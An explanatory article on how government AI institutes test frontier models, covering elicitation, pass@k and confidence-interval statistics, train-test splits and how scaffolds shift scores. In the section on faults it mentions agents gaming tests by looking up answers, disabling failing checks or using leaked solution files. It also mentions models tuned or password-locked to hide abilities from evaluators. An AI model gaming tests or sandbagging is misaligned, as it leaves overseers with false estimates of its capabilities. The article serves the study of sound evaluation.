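# What government AI testers have published on elicitation, statistics and reliability in frontier model evaluations

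## Government AI testers and the ways a test score can mislead

Frontier model evaluations test what the most capable AI models can do. Developers run them on their own models, and since 2023 governments have run them too, largely to learn whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. Government institutes have also published a good deal about the testing itself, including how they get a model to perform at its best and how far they trust the resulting score.

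The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been testing models since November 2023. It published an early account of its methods, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, in October 2024. By then it had published results for four large language models and had tested several models before their release.

Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. It succeeded the US AI Safety Institute and became known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its research blog still uses the name CAISI. Its duties include unclassified evaluations of capabilities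 that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it a year later, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), deals mainly with tests in which a model answers questions. The network plans to follow it with guidance on agents (models that act through software tools), according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation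 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### How one evaluation runs

AISI uses many capture-the-flag challenges, a format borrowed from computer security. In each one, the model has to find a string of text, called the flag, hidden on a target computer. Each challenge is one task.

The run starts with a prompt that describes the goal and the available tools. The model replies with text that may include a command, such as one to list the files in a folder. A language model can't execute commands itself, so the software around it, called the scaffold, runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model's code can do no outside damage. The scaffold then adds the output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model for its next command. A model working in this loop is called an agent. The loop stops when the agent submits a flag or reaches a limit, often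 a token budget, which caps the number of tokens (word fragments) it may read and write.

An attempt is one run from prompt to stop, and a transcript is the full record of it. Evaluators then grade each attempt. For a capture-the-flag task, a few lines of code compare the submitted string with the real flag and give a 1 or a 0. An open-ended question has no single string to match, so evaluators often use an autograder, a second AI model that scores the answer against a rubric. Models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt at the same task may end differently. The International Network notes that setting the temperature, the control for that randomness, to zero does not fully remove the variation, because the provider's way of batching requests also affects the output. Evaluators therefore run several attempts per task, take the share that succeed, and average those shares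 over all the tasks. That average is usually the headline score.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives away *Inspect*, the software it uses for evaluations. According to AISI's documentation, an evaluation in Inspect combines a dataset (the tasks), a solver (the prompting and the agent loop) and a scorer (the grader). Inspect comes with tools including a command line, a Python interpreter and web search.

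### Where the number goes wrong

A headline score depends on the model, prompt, scaffold, budget, tasks and grader. Readers tend to attribute it to the model alone, and so mistake a fault in any other part for a fact about the model.

Several faults lower a model's score. The best known is weak elicitation. Elicitation is work done after training to bring out what a model can do, through better prompts, tools, scaffolds or settings, and a model that fails with a clumsy prompt may succeed with a good one. A low token limit has a similar effect. If an agent needs two million tokens to find the flag and the run stops at one million, it gets a zero, just as a model that could never find the flag would. A broken task, with a missing file or a wrong reference answer, can make success impossible for every model. The International Network also warns that a hosting company may serve a degraded version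 of a model, for instance with its internal numbers stored at lower precision, and that average scores alone may not reveal the problem.

Cheating raises a score because the agent earns points without doing the task. The agent may look up the answer online, switch off the checks that its program fails, or find a solution file left in the test environment. Contamination can also raise a score, because a model that saw the questions or answers in its training data can recall what it should have had to work out. Evaluators can also inflate a score by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they later use for the result.

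Other faults can raise or lower the score. A faulty grader may reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, and the Network advises checking any AI grader against human judgments on a representative sample. The score also depends heavily on chance if the model makes too few attempts. More attempts at the same tasks don't help if there are too few tasks, because the ones chosen may happen to suit one model.

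An accurate score can also be nearly useless. On a saturated test, the best models all score so high that the test no longer distinguishes them. A good score on one thing may also be mistaken for a good score on another. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on CAISI's research blog, gives the example of using a benchmark that measures accuracy on math problems to support a claim about mathematical reasoning.

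Statistics can estimate how much luck affects a score, mostly through two calculations. A single task that a model solves in 3 of 10 attempts illustrates both.

### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

The plain success rate is 30 percent. Often, though, the interesting quantity is the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which the literature calls pass@k, with k for the number of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave what is now the usual way to estimate it. With n attempts on a task and c successes among them,

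$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to pick k attempts out of the n, and the numerator counts the picks that contain only failures. In the example, there are 252 ways to pick five attempts from ten, and 21 of them contain only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92 percent. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30 percent, which is the observed success rate. For k = 8, it gives 100 percent, since only seven attempts failed and any eight must include a success. For a test with many tasks, evaluators compute pass@k for each task and average the results.

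Chen and colleagues showed that calculating pass@5 directly from the observed failure rate gives a biased estimate. If seven of ten attempts fail, this shortcut puts the chance that five independent attempts all fail at 0.7⁵, which makes pass@5 about 83 percent. But the 30 percent success rate is itself an estimate from ten attempts, and errors in it do not cancel. An observed rate of 20 percent would give a pass@5 of 67 percent and an observed rate of 40 percent would give 92 percent, so an estimate ten points too low lowers pass@5 by 16 points, while one ten points too high raises it by only 9. Averaged over many experiments, the shortcut's result is too low. The formula avoids this bias because any five of the ten attempts are a fair sample of five, and it averages over all 252 such samples.

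A model's reported score can change greatly with k, the number of attempts it gets at each problem. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8 percent of them with one attempt at each and 70.2 percent with a hundred. Both scores are correct, but either is hard to use if the report doesn't give k.

A high pass@k score is also useful only if someone can recognize the successful attempt. Codex-S, a version of the model with extra training, solved 37.7 percent of the problems in one attempt. With a hundred attempts per problem, it solved 77.5 percent when the test's own checks picked out a working program, but 44.5 percent when the program chosen was the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. A high k makes sense for measuring the threat from an attacker trying to break into a computer,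 who learns at once whether an attempt worked, but pass@1 is a more accurate measure for a user who can't check the answer.

The best settings also depend on k. For one mid-sized version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of the k attempts has to succeed.

### How wide the uncertainty is

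Suppose the evaluators could repeat the toy task forever with the same model and set-up. The share of successes would settle at some value, the true success rate. Ten attempts only hint at it. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range that a particular recipe computes from the data, and what makes it a 95 percent interval is the recipe's track record: over many repetitions of the whole experiment, about 95 percent of the ranges would contain the true rate. (A credible interval, its counterpart in Bayesian statistics, supports the more direct statement that the true rate lies inside with 95 percent probability, given the data and a stated starting assumption.)

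For pass/fail scores the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics*, part of the Inspect documentation, recommends the Wilson method. It keeps every possible true rate p that would make the observed rate p̂ unsurprising, meaning within 1.96 standard errors:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p̂ = 0.3 and n = 10, the values of p that satisfy this condition run from about 11 to 60 percent. That range includes both a model that nearly always fails the task and one that solves it more often than not. The corresponding values of pass@5 run from roughly 43 to 99 percent. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval for the success rate shrinks to about 22 to 40 percent. It is a little more than a third as wide, but requires ten times the attempts and roughly ten times the cost.

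The simpler textbook method puts the observed rate in place of p under the square root. On the toy task it gives 2 to 58 percent, which is not far off. But it is unreliable when the observed rate is close to 0 or 100 percent, as it often is in safety tests. If a model fails all ten attempts, the textbook interval runs from zero to zero, as though ten failures had proved that the model can never succeed. The Wilson interval runs from zero to about 28 percent. A model that solves a dangerous task one time in four still has a nearly 6 percent chance of failing ten times in a row.

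Even when calculated correctly, the interval above reflects only chance variation across attempts at a single task, and it assumes those attempts are independent. It does not show how the model would perform on other tasks. It also does not widen when the budget is too small or the grader is wrong, so a thousand attempts with a broken grader will produce a narrow interval around a false number. On a test with many tasks, attempts at the same task tend to have similar results, so ten attempts at each of twenty tasks provide less information about the model than one attempt at each of two hundred tasks. Inspect can correct for this by reducing the effective sample size. Hierarchical models, which use results from related tasks when estimating each one, account for it more fully.

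### What AISI advised in 2024, and what it could not yet do

AISI meant its October 2024 post to start a conversation rather than offer firm recommendations, but much of the advice has lasted. The institute advised evaluators to tune prompts on one set of tasks and report results on another, as machine learning researchers have long done. It calibrated its autograders against scores from human experts. For tasks beyond current models, it suggested partial credit or intermediate milestones, so that a test would show progress before a model's first full success.

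AISI also practiced a form of preregistration. Before it got access to a new model, the team wrote down and approved the planned experiments, the elicitation procedure and a draft of the report, including the kinds of headline statement it expected to make. It left the final prompts and settings open because it could not choose them without trying the model. AISI prepared this way mainly because an imminent release leaves little time for quality checks, and it wanted to do as many as it could beforehand. Fixing the analysis in advance also gives a team less freedom to look for a striking result afterwards, though the post does not stress this benefit.

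AISI wrote that automated tests could not support strong claims in isolation. It planned three tiers of testing. The first would use automated tests, finished within days, to flag possible concerns. If they flagged any, testers would spend one to two weeks on work with more manual elicitation. The most worrying cases would get several weeks of expert probing, possibly with studies of how much a model helps human users. AISI acknowledged that it was an open question whether the first tier could substitute for the later ones. This mattered because a false negative in the first tier would mean that nobody ran the second. AISI had also not decided whether to build many narrow agent tasks or fewer large, realistic ones.

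The post barely covers statistical uncertainty. Its advice on developing tests has headings for baselines, elicitation, scoring, prediction and preregistration, but none for error bars. In a later CAISI post, Keller and colleagues list uncertainty among the open problems and complain that some published benchmark results still omit error bars.

Of the gaps in its testing, AISI was most frank about elicitation. It listed five methods: prompt design, the choice of settings such as temperature, additional training, getting around a model's safeguards, and scaffolding. Even with these, AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated user could. It also had not settled how much effort to spend on each model. Extra work on one model brings its score closer to that level, but makes comparisons with models that got less work harder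 to interpret.

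## The UK institute's protocol for elicitation experiments

In July 2025, AISI published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which calls elicitation "part science, part craft". It says that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models or tasks, which makes it hard to build on earlier lessons. To make this work more rigorous, AISI's Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardizing it across the institute's areas of testing, which include cyberattacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. The team produced a checklist of good practice.

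An elicitation experiment measures how much a new prompt, tool or scaffold changes a model's score. The techniques AISI counts as elicitation also include rules for picking the best of several answers and set-ups in which copies of the model criticize one another's work.

### What the checklist covers

The checklist includes a requirement for an appropriate baseline. If an agent with a new planning prompt solves 12 of 20 tasks, we can't tell whether the prompt helped unless we know how many the same agent solves without it. Almost any scaffold looks impressive compared with a bare model with no tools, but much less so compared with the best scaffold already in use.

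Researchers following the checklist also settle on a specific type of analysis. A team that wants to know whether planning prompts help in general should change only the prompt and test it on several models. A team that wants the highest score from one model can change five things at once, since it doesn't need to know which of them worked. If researchers choose between these aims after seeing the results, they may present a high score found by luck as evidence that a kind of prompt helps in general. The next item is a pilot study, a small first run that can reveal a broken tool before the team has spent its budget.

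As in 2024, AISI tells researchers to avoid data leakage, in which information about the test tasks influences the tuning. It also tells them to allow for differences between the tuning tasks and the test tasks, since a scaffold refined on website break-ins may not help with code-breaking.

AISI has its researchers report negative as well as positive results in a shared format, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. This also has a statistical benefit, because readers who know that a team tried forty prompts will trust the best prompt's score less than if the team had tried two.

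According to the rest of the checklist, researchers should find and fix "egregious failures", make sure the model has suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that might help, including chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this guidance as evolving norms and has a working group on them.

The post doesn't define an egregious failure. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, had distinguished types of failure more carefully in its elicitation guidelines the year before. METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with ability and an easy fix would work on every task. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the agent may submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons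 wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR also recognizes tradeoffs, where a fix for one task may hurt performance on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators repair spurious failures even during the final test, by patching the run, repeating it or counting it as a success. They may work on real failures only before that test, using a separate set of development tasks. They can treat tradeoffs as either kind of failure.

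Evaluators should be careful about repeating failed runs, because doing so tends to raise the score even when the failures were genuine. A model that succeeds half the time will fail about 50 of 100 attempts. If evaluators wrongly class ten of those failures as spurious and repeat them, about five will succeed, and the score will rise to 55 percent. METR's rule is that researchers should never use their discretion over reruns to lower the total score. This makes it harder for a developer to make a dangerous model look harmless, but it doesn't prevent errors that inflate the score.

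### The claim that elicitation equals five to twenty times more training

To show why elicitation matters, AISI wrote that it can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the computation that goes into training a model. The figures almost certainly come from a paper published in December 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed fourteen examples of what they call post-training enhancements. To compare them, they defined the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with the enhancement. Then estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without it:

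$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

For instance, on some math tests, chain-of-thought prompting improved the scores of a version of Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. The larger version took about nine times as much compute to train, so the gain from prompting was equivalent to using about nine times the training compute.

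Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. AISI described these lower bounds as the two ends of a range, but the estimates varied much more widely. Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain equivalent to more than twenty times the compute on tests of factual knowledge but no significant gain on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

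The estimates were also rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from papers whose authors had reasons to choose flattering tests. Some of the larger models had received too little training for their size, which made the enhancements look better by comparison. When the team recalculated the chain-of-thought gain with data from newer models, it was much lower. They could give no figure for many agent scaffolds, the enhancements that matter most for testing agents, because a bare language model can't do the task however much compute goes into its training.

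The figure describes older models such as GPT-3 and PaLM. Developers now routinely build in several of the enhancements, including training on human instructions and step-by-step reasoning, so the models an evaluator tests in 2026 already have those gains. Direct measurements of how much scaffolds improve recent models are a better guide to the gains that remain.

### Splitting the tasks three ways

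In July 2026, a year after AISI's post warned about data leakage, the International Network published guidance that included a procedure for preventing it. The Network calls tuning and reporting results on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap, and refers readers to AISI's protocol for more detail.

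Evaluators use an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 tasks to try things by hand and see how the model behaves. They compare prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 percent of the tasks. The remaining 20 to 30 percent form the evaluation set, which they don't look at until they have finished tuning and settled everything else. They then run the model on it and report that score.

For example, an evaluator might skip the split, write twenty prompts and try each on the same 20 tasks. With any of the prompts, the model has a 50 percent chance of solving each task. By luck, some prompts will score 8 out of 20 and others 12 or 13. The evaluator keeps the prompt with the highest score, which will be about 71 percent on average. On fresh tasks, that prompt would score about 50 percent.

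The size of the error follows approximately from

$$\text{expected best score} \approx p + z_m\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here p is the true success rate and n is the number of tasks, so the square root is the standard error of one prompt's score, about 11 points for 20 tasks. The factor z_m is the average value of the largest of m random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.87 for twenty prompts and 1.16 for five. The expected best score is about 63 percent with five prompts and 20 tasks, and about 57 percent with twenty prompts and 200 tasks.

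Luck matters somewhat less in real tests than in this example. Some real tasks are easy or hard with every prompt, which leaves less room for luck, and real prompts differ in quality, so part of the winning prompt's lead is genuine. The evaluator can't tell how much from the tuning scores alone, but can find out by testing that prompt on fresh tasks.

The formula also shows why the Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is typically what matters. With 2,000 tasks, a tuning set of 400 would already keep the effect of luck small, and the evaluator could report results on most of the remaining tasks.

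On a small test, the recommended split makes the estimate much less precise. An evaluator with 100 tasks might use 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final score. If the model solves 12 of the 24, the 95 percent interval for its success rate runs from about 31 to 69 percent. If all 100 tasks were used for the final score and the model solved 50, the interval would run from about 40 to 60 percent. The split removes a bias, but for a team that plans to try only two or three prompts, that may not justify the loss of precision.

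Agent tests are affected most, because their tasks are expensive to build and so evaluators have fewer of them. A suite of 20 tasks would leave 4 to 6 for the final score. The Network wrote its guidance for simpler tests, but says many of the practices apply to agents too.

### Which settings to record

The Network wants evaluators to record every change they make while tuning, why they made it and what effect it had, along with the settings they discarded. It singles out several settings that can change a score even when the model stays the same.

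Temperature, top_k and top_p control randomness. Top_k limits each choice to the k most probable tokens, and top_p limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Reasoning effort sets how much a model reasons before it answers. More effort usually raises both the score and the cost, and this trade-off can be especially sharp in advanced mathematics. Evaluators should report the level they used and match it to the purpose of the test. The token budget for agents raises a similar issue.

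They should also name the provider that ran the model, because numerical precision varies between providers, and the length of text that the same model can take in may vary too.

When a developer's safeguards are on, a refusal can look like an inability, and the score reflects the model's refusals as well as its capabilities. The Network asks evaluators to state whether safeguards were on or off and why, and to describe any attempts to get around them and what effect those attempts had. It acknowledges that no robust method exists for avoiding unintended refusals and suggests checking the logs for them.

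A software bug or a badly formatted conversation template may also degrade a model's performance. The Network considers this a particular risk when evaluators host a model themselves. It suggests running the exploratory set to check whether the results roughly match the developer's published scores.

With so few tasks, that check will catch only severe faults. A healthy model might solve 80 percent of such tasks and a degraded copy 60 percent. On five tasks, the healthy model would then solve three or fewer about 26 percent of the time, and the degraded copy would solve four or five about 34 percent of the time. A larger sample from the tuning set would be a better test.

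### The same conditions or the best conditions

Tuning makes it harder to compare models. Suppose model A scores 60 percent on a test and model B scores 45 percent with the same prompt. The evaluators then tune a prompt for each model, and on fresh tasks A scores 62 percent and B scores 64 percent. A company that will use the original prompt should prefer A, but an official who wants to know what either model could do for a determined user should look at the tuned scores, which are nearly equal.

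The Network deals with this by separating how a model produces its answers from how evaluators judge them. Evaluators should always judge every model with the same rubric and grader. How far they should standardize the prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. They should hold a prompt constant to learn whether it suits one model better than another, but they need conditions that suit the model to learn what it is capable of.

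By February 2026, the Network's members had agreed that some evaluations should measure best-case performance and others performance in expected real-world use, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

AISI noted in 2024 that unequal effort makes comparisons hard to interpret. Even if evaluators gave each model the same number of prompts and hours of work, a team that has worked with one developer's models for years would probably get more out of an hour with them. Publishing each model's scores with shared prompts and with tuned prompts, along with the effort behind each score, would let readers see how much the ranking depends on which prompts are used.

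### Elicitation effort as a measure of attackers' skill

For dangerous capabilities, the right amount of elicitation depends on who might misuse the model. AISI suggests using elicitation experiments to represent different attackers, who vary in their technical ability to apply elicitation methods, their expertise in the subject (which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers), and their computing resources.

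A plain prompt and a single attempt could then represent a novice. Prompts written by a specialist could represent a skilled individual, and an expensive team of agents could represent a well-funded group. If the model succeeds only with the team of agents, fewer people can exploit it than if it succeeds with a plain prompt and a single attempt.

Whether an attacker can alter the model also matters. METR points out that someone who steals a model, or downloads an openly released one, can train it further. If a model is widely available, many users will try many approaches, and an evaluator has to anticipate the best of them. METR adds that outside testers may worry that a developer has adjusted a model to fail the particular tasks in an evaluation, and active elicitation makes this harder to do.

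Reports rarely make the intended attacker clear enough, and the Canadian member of the Network has asked for more detail. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), says evaluators should state whether a test represents typical users, specialists or malicious users, and whether it represents a single try or someone asking in hundreds of different ways.

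Developers also have trouble with this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they justify their elicitation as comprehensive enough to match what attackers would do. One company scored 50 percent on that criterion. Its framework listed prompt engineering, further training and tools, but did not relate them to how hard an attacker would try.

The approach also has a weakness that better reporting won't fix. AISI's post lists how attackers differ but gives no levels, such as how many hours or dollars a skilled criminal would spend, and any level would also go out of date as good scaffolds become free to download. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for measuring the upper bound partly because what is possible only under favorable conditions today may soon be widespread.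 They favor a small number of long, realistic tasks in which people step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA. This method would be impractical across hundreds of tasks.

AISI thinks the same idea might also help with forecasting. If heavy elicitation makes today's model perform as well as the next one will with little elicitation, an expensive experiment now could give early warning of capabilities that will later be easy to elicit. AISI's post describes this as a promising possibility but reports no forecasts that would test it.

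### Missing evidence and no rule for stopping

AISI gives good reasons for each part of its protocol, but the post presents no evidence that teams who follow it get better estimates. An experiment could test this by giving two groups equal time with the same model, one with the checklist and one without, and then giving a third group far longer to try to beat both. The better estimate would be the one closer to the third group's score.

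METR proposed a similar check for its own guidelines, in which a second team tries to improve significantly on the first team's result. It also suggested trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Because the researchers know what the model can do, they can see how much of the hidden ability the evaluators recover. METR said it had not tested its guidelines by experiment and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

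The other gap is that neither AISI's post nor the Network's document gives a rule for when to stop elicitation, even though one more prompt might always help. METR's guidelines allow evaluators to stop once they have dealt with all spurious failures and either addressed every major type of failure or fixed the five most important causes and found that new ones keep emerging. This rule is easy to apply and audit, but the number five is a judgment, and the rule does not depend on how much the last fix improved the score.

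AISI's later tool optstop solves a different problem. AISI says it ends a test when the estimates are precise or stable enough. That can save money on repeated attempts, but a precise estimate of how a model performs with a poor prompt doesn't justify ending the search for a better prompt.

A more useful rule would need data on what extra effort achieves. AISI researchers point out in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let the agent solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of work would help. Evaluators could plot the score on fresh tasks against the hours spent. A flat curve would suggest that the team had run out of ideas that work, though another team might have better ones.

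Until such data exist, evaluators can only assume that their elicitation is adequate, and *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that they should state and defend that assumption openly. To leave room for error, Davidson and colleagues recommend treating any measured dangerous capability as a lower bound and introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level that would cause alarm. Their example is a 2023 policy in which Anthropic counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10 percent of the time, and considered its threshold met if the model passed half the tasks.

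## How scaffolds, tools and settings changed scores in government tests

Neither AISI's protocol nor the International Network's guidance gives a typical figure for how much a score changes when evaluators change the scaffold, but both bodies have published some measurements elsewhere.

### What a scaffold does

Scaffolds differ in how they organize the loop of commands and results. In a common design called ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting until it submits an answer. Other designs split the work into roles, often with the same model in each. For example, a planner might write a list of steps for an executor to follow, which can keep the agent on track during a long task but can also commit it to a bad plan. Some scaffolds let the agent give up, which saves money but loses any success that would have come later.

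The scaffold also gives the model a list of its tools and must detect when a reply contains a call to one. If the model writes its calls in an unexpected format, the scaffold may process them as ordinary text and not run the tools. Many scaffolds also cut off long tool outputs, which sometimes removes the clue the agent needs.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long attempt the scaffold has to drop or summarize earlier material. This lets the agent keep working, but it may lose the record of what it has already tried.

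When a tool call fails, the scaffold can return the error message so the model can correct its mistake, or it can end the attempt. The scaffold can also collect several answers and choose among them by a vote or by asking a model to rate them. As the Codex-S results showed, much of the benefit of extra attempts disappears if the scaffold chooses poorly.

### AISI's measurements

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, has two findings on scaffolds. The first comes from SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering tasks. The institute compared the strongest model of each period in a minimal ReAct scaffold with the strongest agent that used an outside developer's scaffold. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffold gave "an almost 40% increase" in the success rate. It is unclear whether this means percentage points or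 a relative increase. If the minimal agent solved 40 percent of the tasks, the better one would have solved nearly 80 percent in the first case and about 56 percent in the second.

Historically, a new model in a minimal scaffold scored lower on SWE-bench than the previous generation's best agent. The gap had begun to narrow by the latest tests, but UK AISI could not tell whether scaffolds now mattered less, the benchmark was nearly saturated, or scaffold developers had yet to catch up with the newest models. Because SWE-bench is public, developers could also have tuned their scaffolds to its tasks, which would make the gap look larger than it would be on new tasks.

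For the second finding, the institute spent two weeks improving its own scaffold for cyber tasks. Researchers changed the tool for running shell commands, the system prompt and the agent's design, and the same model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold needed about 13 percent as many tokens as an unoptimized one to reach a 25 percent success rate, so a poor scaffold lowers scores most when the token budget is tight.

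The institute calls the tasks behind the 10-point gain a development set in the main text, but says in the chart's caption that the researchers tuned on a separate one. If they measured the gain on the tasks they had used for tuning, it is probably too high.

### The same tests in several institutes

Joint exercises by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes show how far results can differ when several competent teams test the same model. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results of the first exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's openly released Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024.

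On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason before answering. The model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test and 96.4 percent in the American one, although these two teams had used the same examples. After sharing code and transcripts, the teams traced the differences to token limits and to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text. The test set-up had caused more than 60 percent of the errors in Singapore's first result, and Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

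The teams deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. Its F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model gives. The British team used basic instructions and no examples and got 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time on detailed instructions and got 82.7. The British and American teams reported uncertainties of 0.4 and 0.3 points, which didn't include the effect of using another team's prompt. That could move the score by nearly ten points. Because the American team changed two things at once, readers can't tell from its result which of them helped.

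*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Singapore ran all the tests. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different hosting, to see whether hosting affected the results. The main findings come from one run per language, after repeat runs in English and Japanese had given sufficiently similar results.

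### Changing one setting at a time

The third exercise was the first on agents. The Network published it in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the cyber tests on two openly released models, labeled E and F. They used two sets of capture-the-flag tasks: Cybench, with 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, with 79 that proved much easier. In the standard set-up, each agent had tools for running shell commands and Python, and made ten attempts per task at a temperature of 0.7, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The teams then changed one setting at a time.

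Prompts that asked for more explicit reasoning did not help. On Intercode, Model E's score fell from 67.5 percent to 62.0 with one such prompt and to 62.8 with another that included a worked example. Model F's score fell from 56.5 percent to 55.6 and 50.8, respectively, with the same prompts. In a statistical model of all the runs, the prompts had no significant effect.

Removing a tool affected scores less than token use. The teams removed either the Python tool or the shell tools but left the programs installed, and the agents found simple workarounds, such as running shell commands from inside Python. Scores fell somewhat, though again not significantly. But on Intercode, removing the Python tool increased token use about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. With a much lower token limit, the same change could have made them fail many more tasks.

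Temperature affected only one of the models. When it was raised from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E issued more than twice as many distinct tool calls on Intercode, but its average score fell by about 39 percent. Model F's score changed little, perhaps because its top_p and top_k settings already excluded unlikely tokens. Seah and colleagues' key findings list Model F as the one that declined, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats this, but the detailed analysis shows it was Model E.

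Doubling Model E's token limit to 5 million barely improved its score on Cybench, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failed attempts, because it used many of the extra tokens to repeat itself. The Network warned that more capable models might make better use of them.

The tests covered only two models and few variations, and the intervals were wide, so a result that isn't significant doesn't show that a setting has no effect. The transcripts also suggest that faults in the set-up lowered the scores. One Intercode prompt misnamed a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment problems, such as missing files or timeouts, in 13 percent of Model E's failures and 40 percent of Model F's, but such a search also catches problems the agent could have worked around.

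Some failures that Seah and colleagues attribute to the models may have been caused by the scaffold. In their example of "stagnant reasoning", Model E wrote out a call to the tool for giving up and said that the system did not respond to tool calls, then wrote the same thing on the next turn. The model may have been stuck in a loop, but the transcript would look the same if the scaffold had failed to recognize the calls. In a third of its attempts, Model F called tools that did not exist, usually one named "unknown". A fault in the software that translated its output could also produce that name.

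The exercise's other half tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. In these tests, a poor set-up could make a model look safer, because failed tool calls, which lower a score for ability, can be mistaken for good behavior. Canadian researchers found that agents working in Farsi often completed only part of a harmful task that they would have finished in English, because more of their tool calls failed. The researchers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

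### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a controlled comparison run outside government. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that may require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and planned three attempts at each of 139 questions for every combination of five models and three scaffolds, or 6,255 attempts. GAIA's official scorer graded the answers without an AI judge. Contrary to the original plan, the models' extended reasoning was off throughout, so the scores don't measure performance with it on.

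One scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In the second, a planner proposed steps, an actor carried them out and a rater decided whether the answer was good enough. The third had a planner write one plan, which an executor then followed. These are the success rates on the 86 harder questions, in percent:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Planner-actor-rater minus planner-executor (95% interval) |
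|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | +26.2 (16.8 to 35.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | +3.5 (−4.3 to 11.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | +1.3 (−3.5 to 6.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | −10.9 (−18.6 to −3.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | −4.3 (−8.9 to 0.8) |

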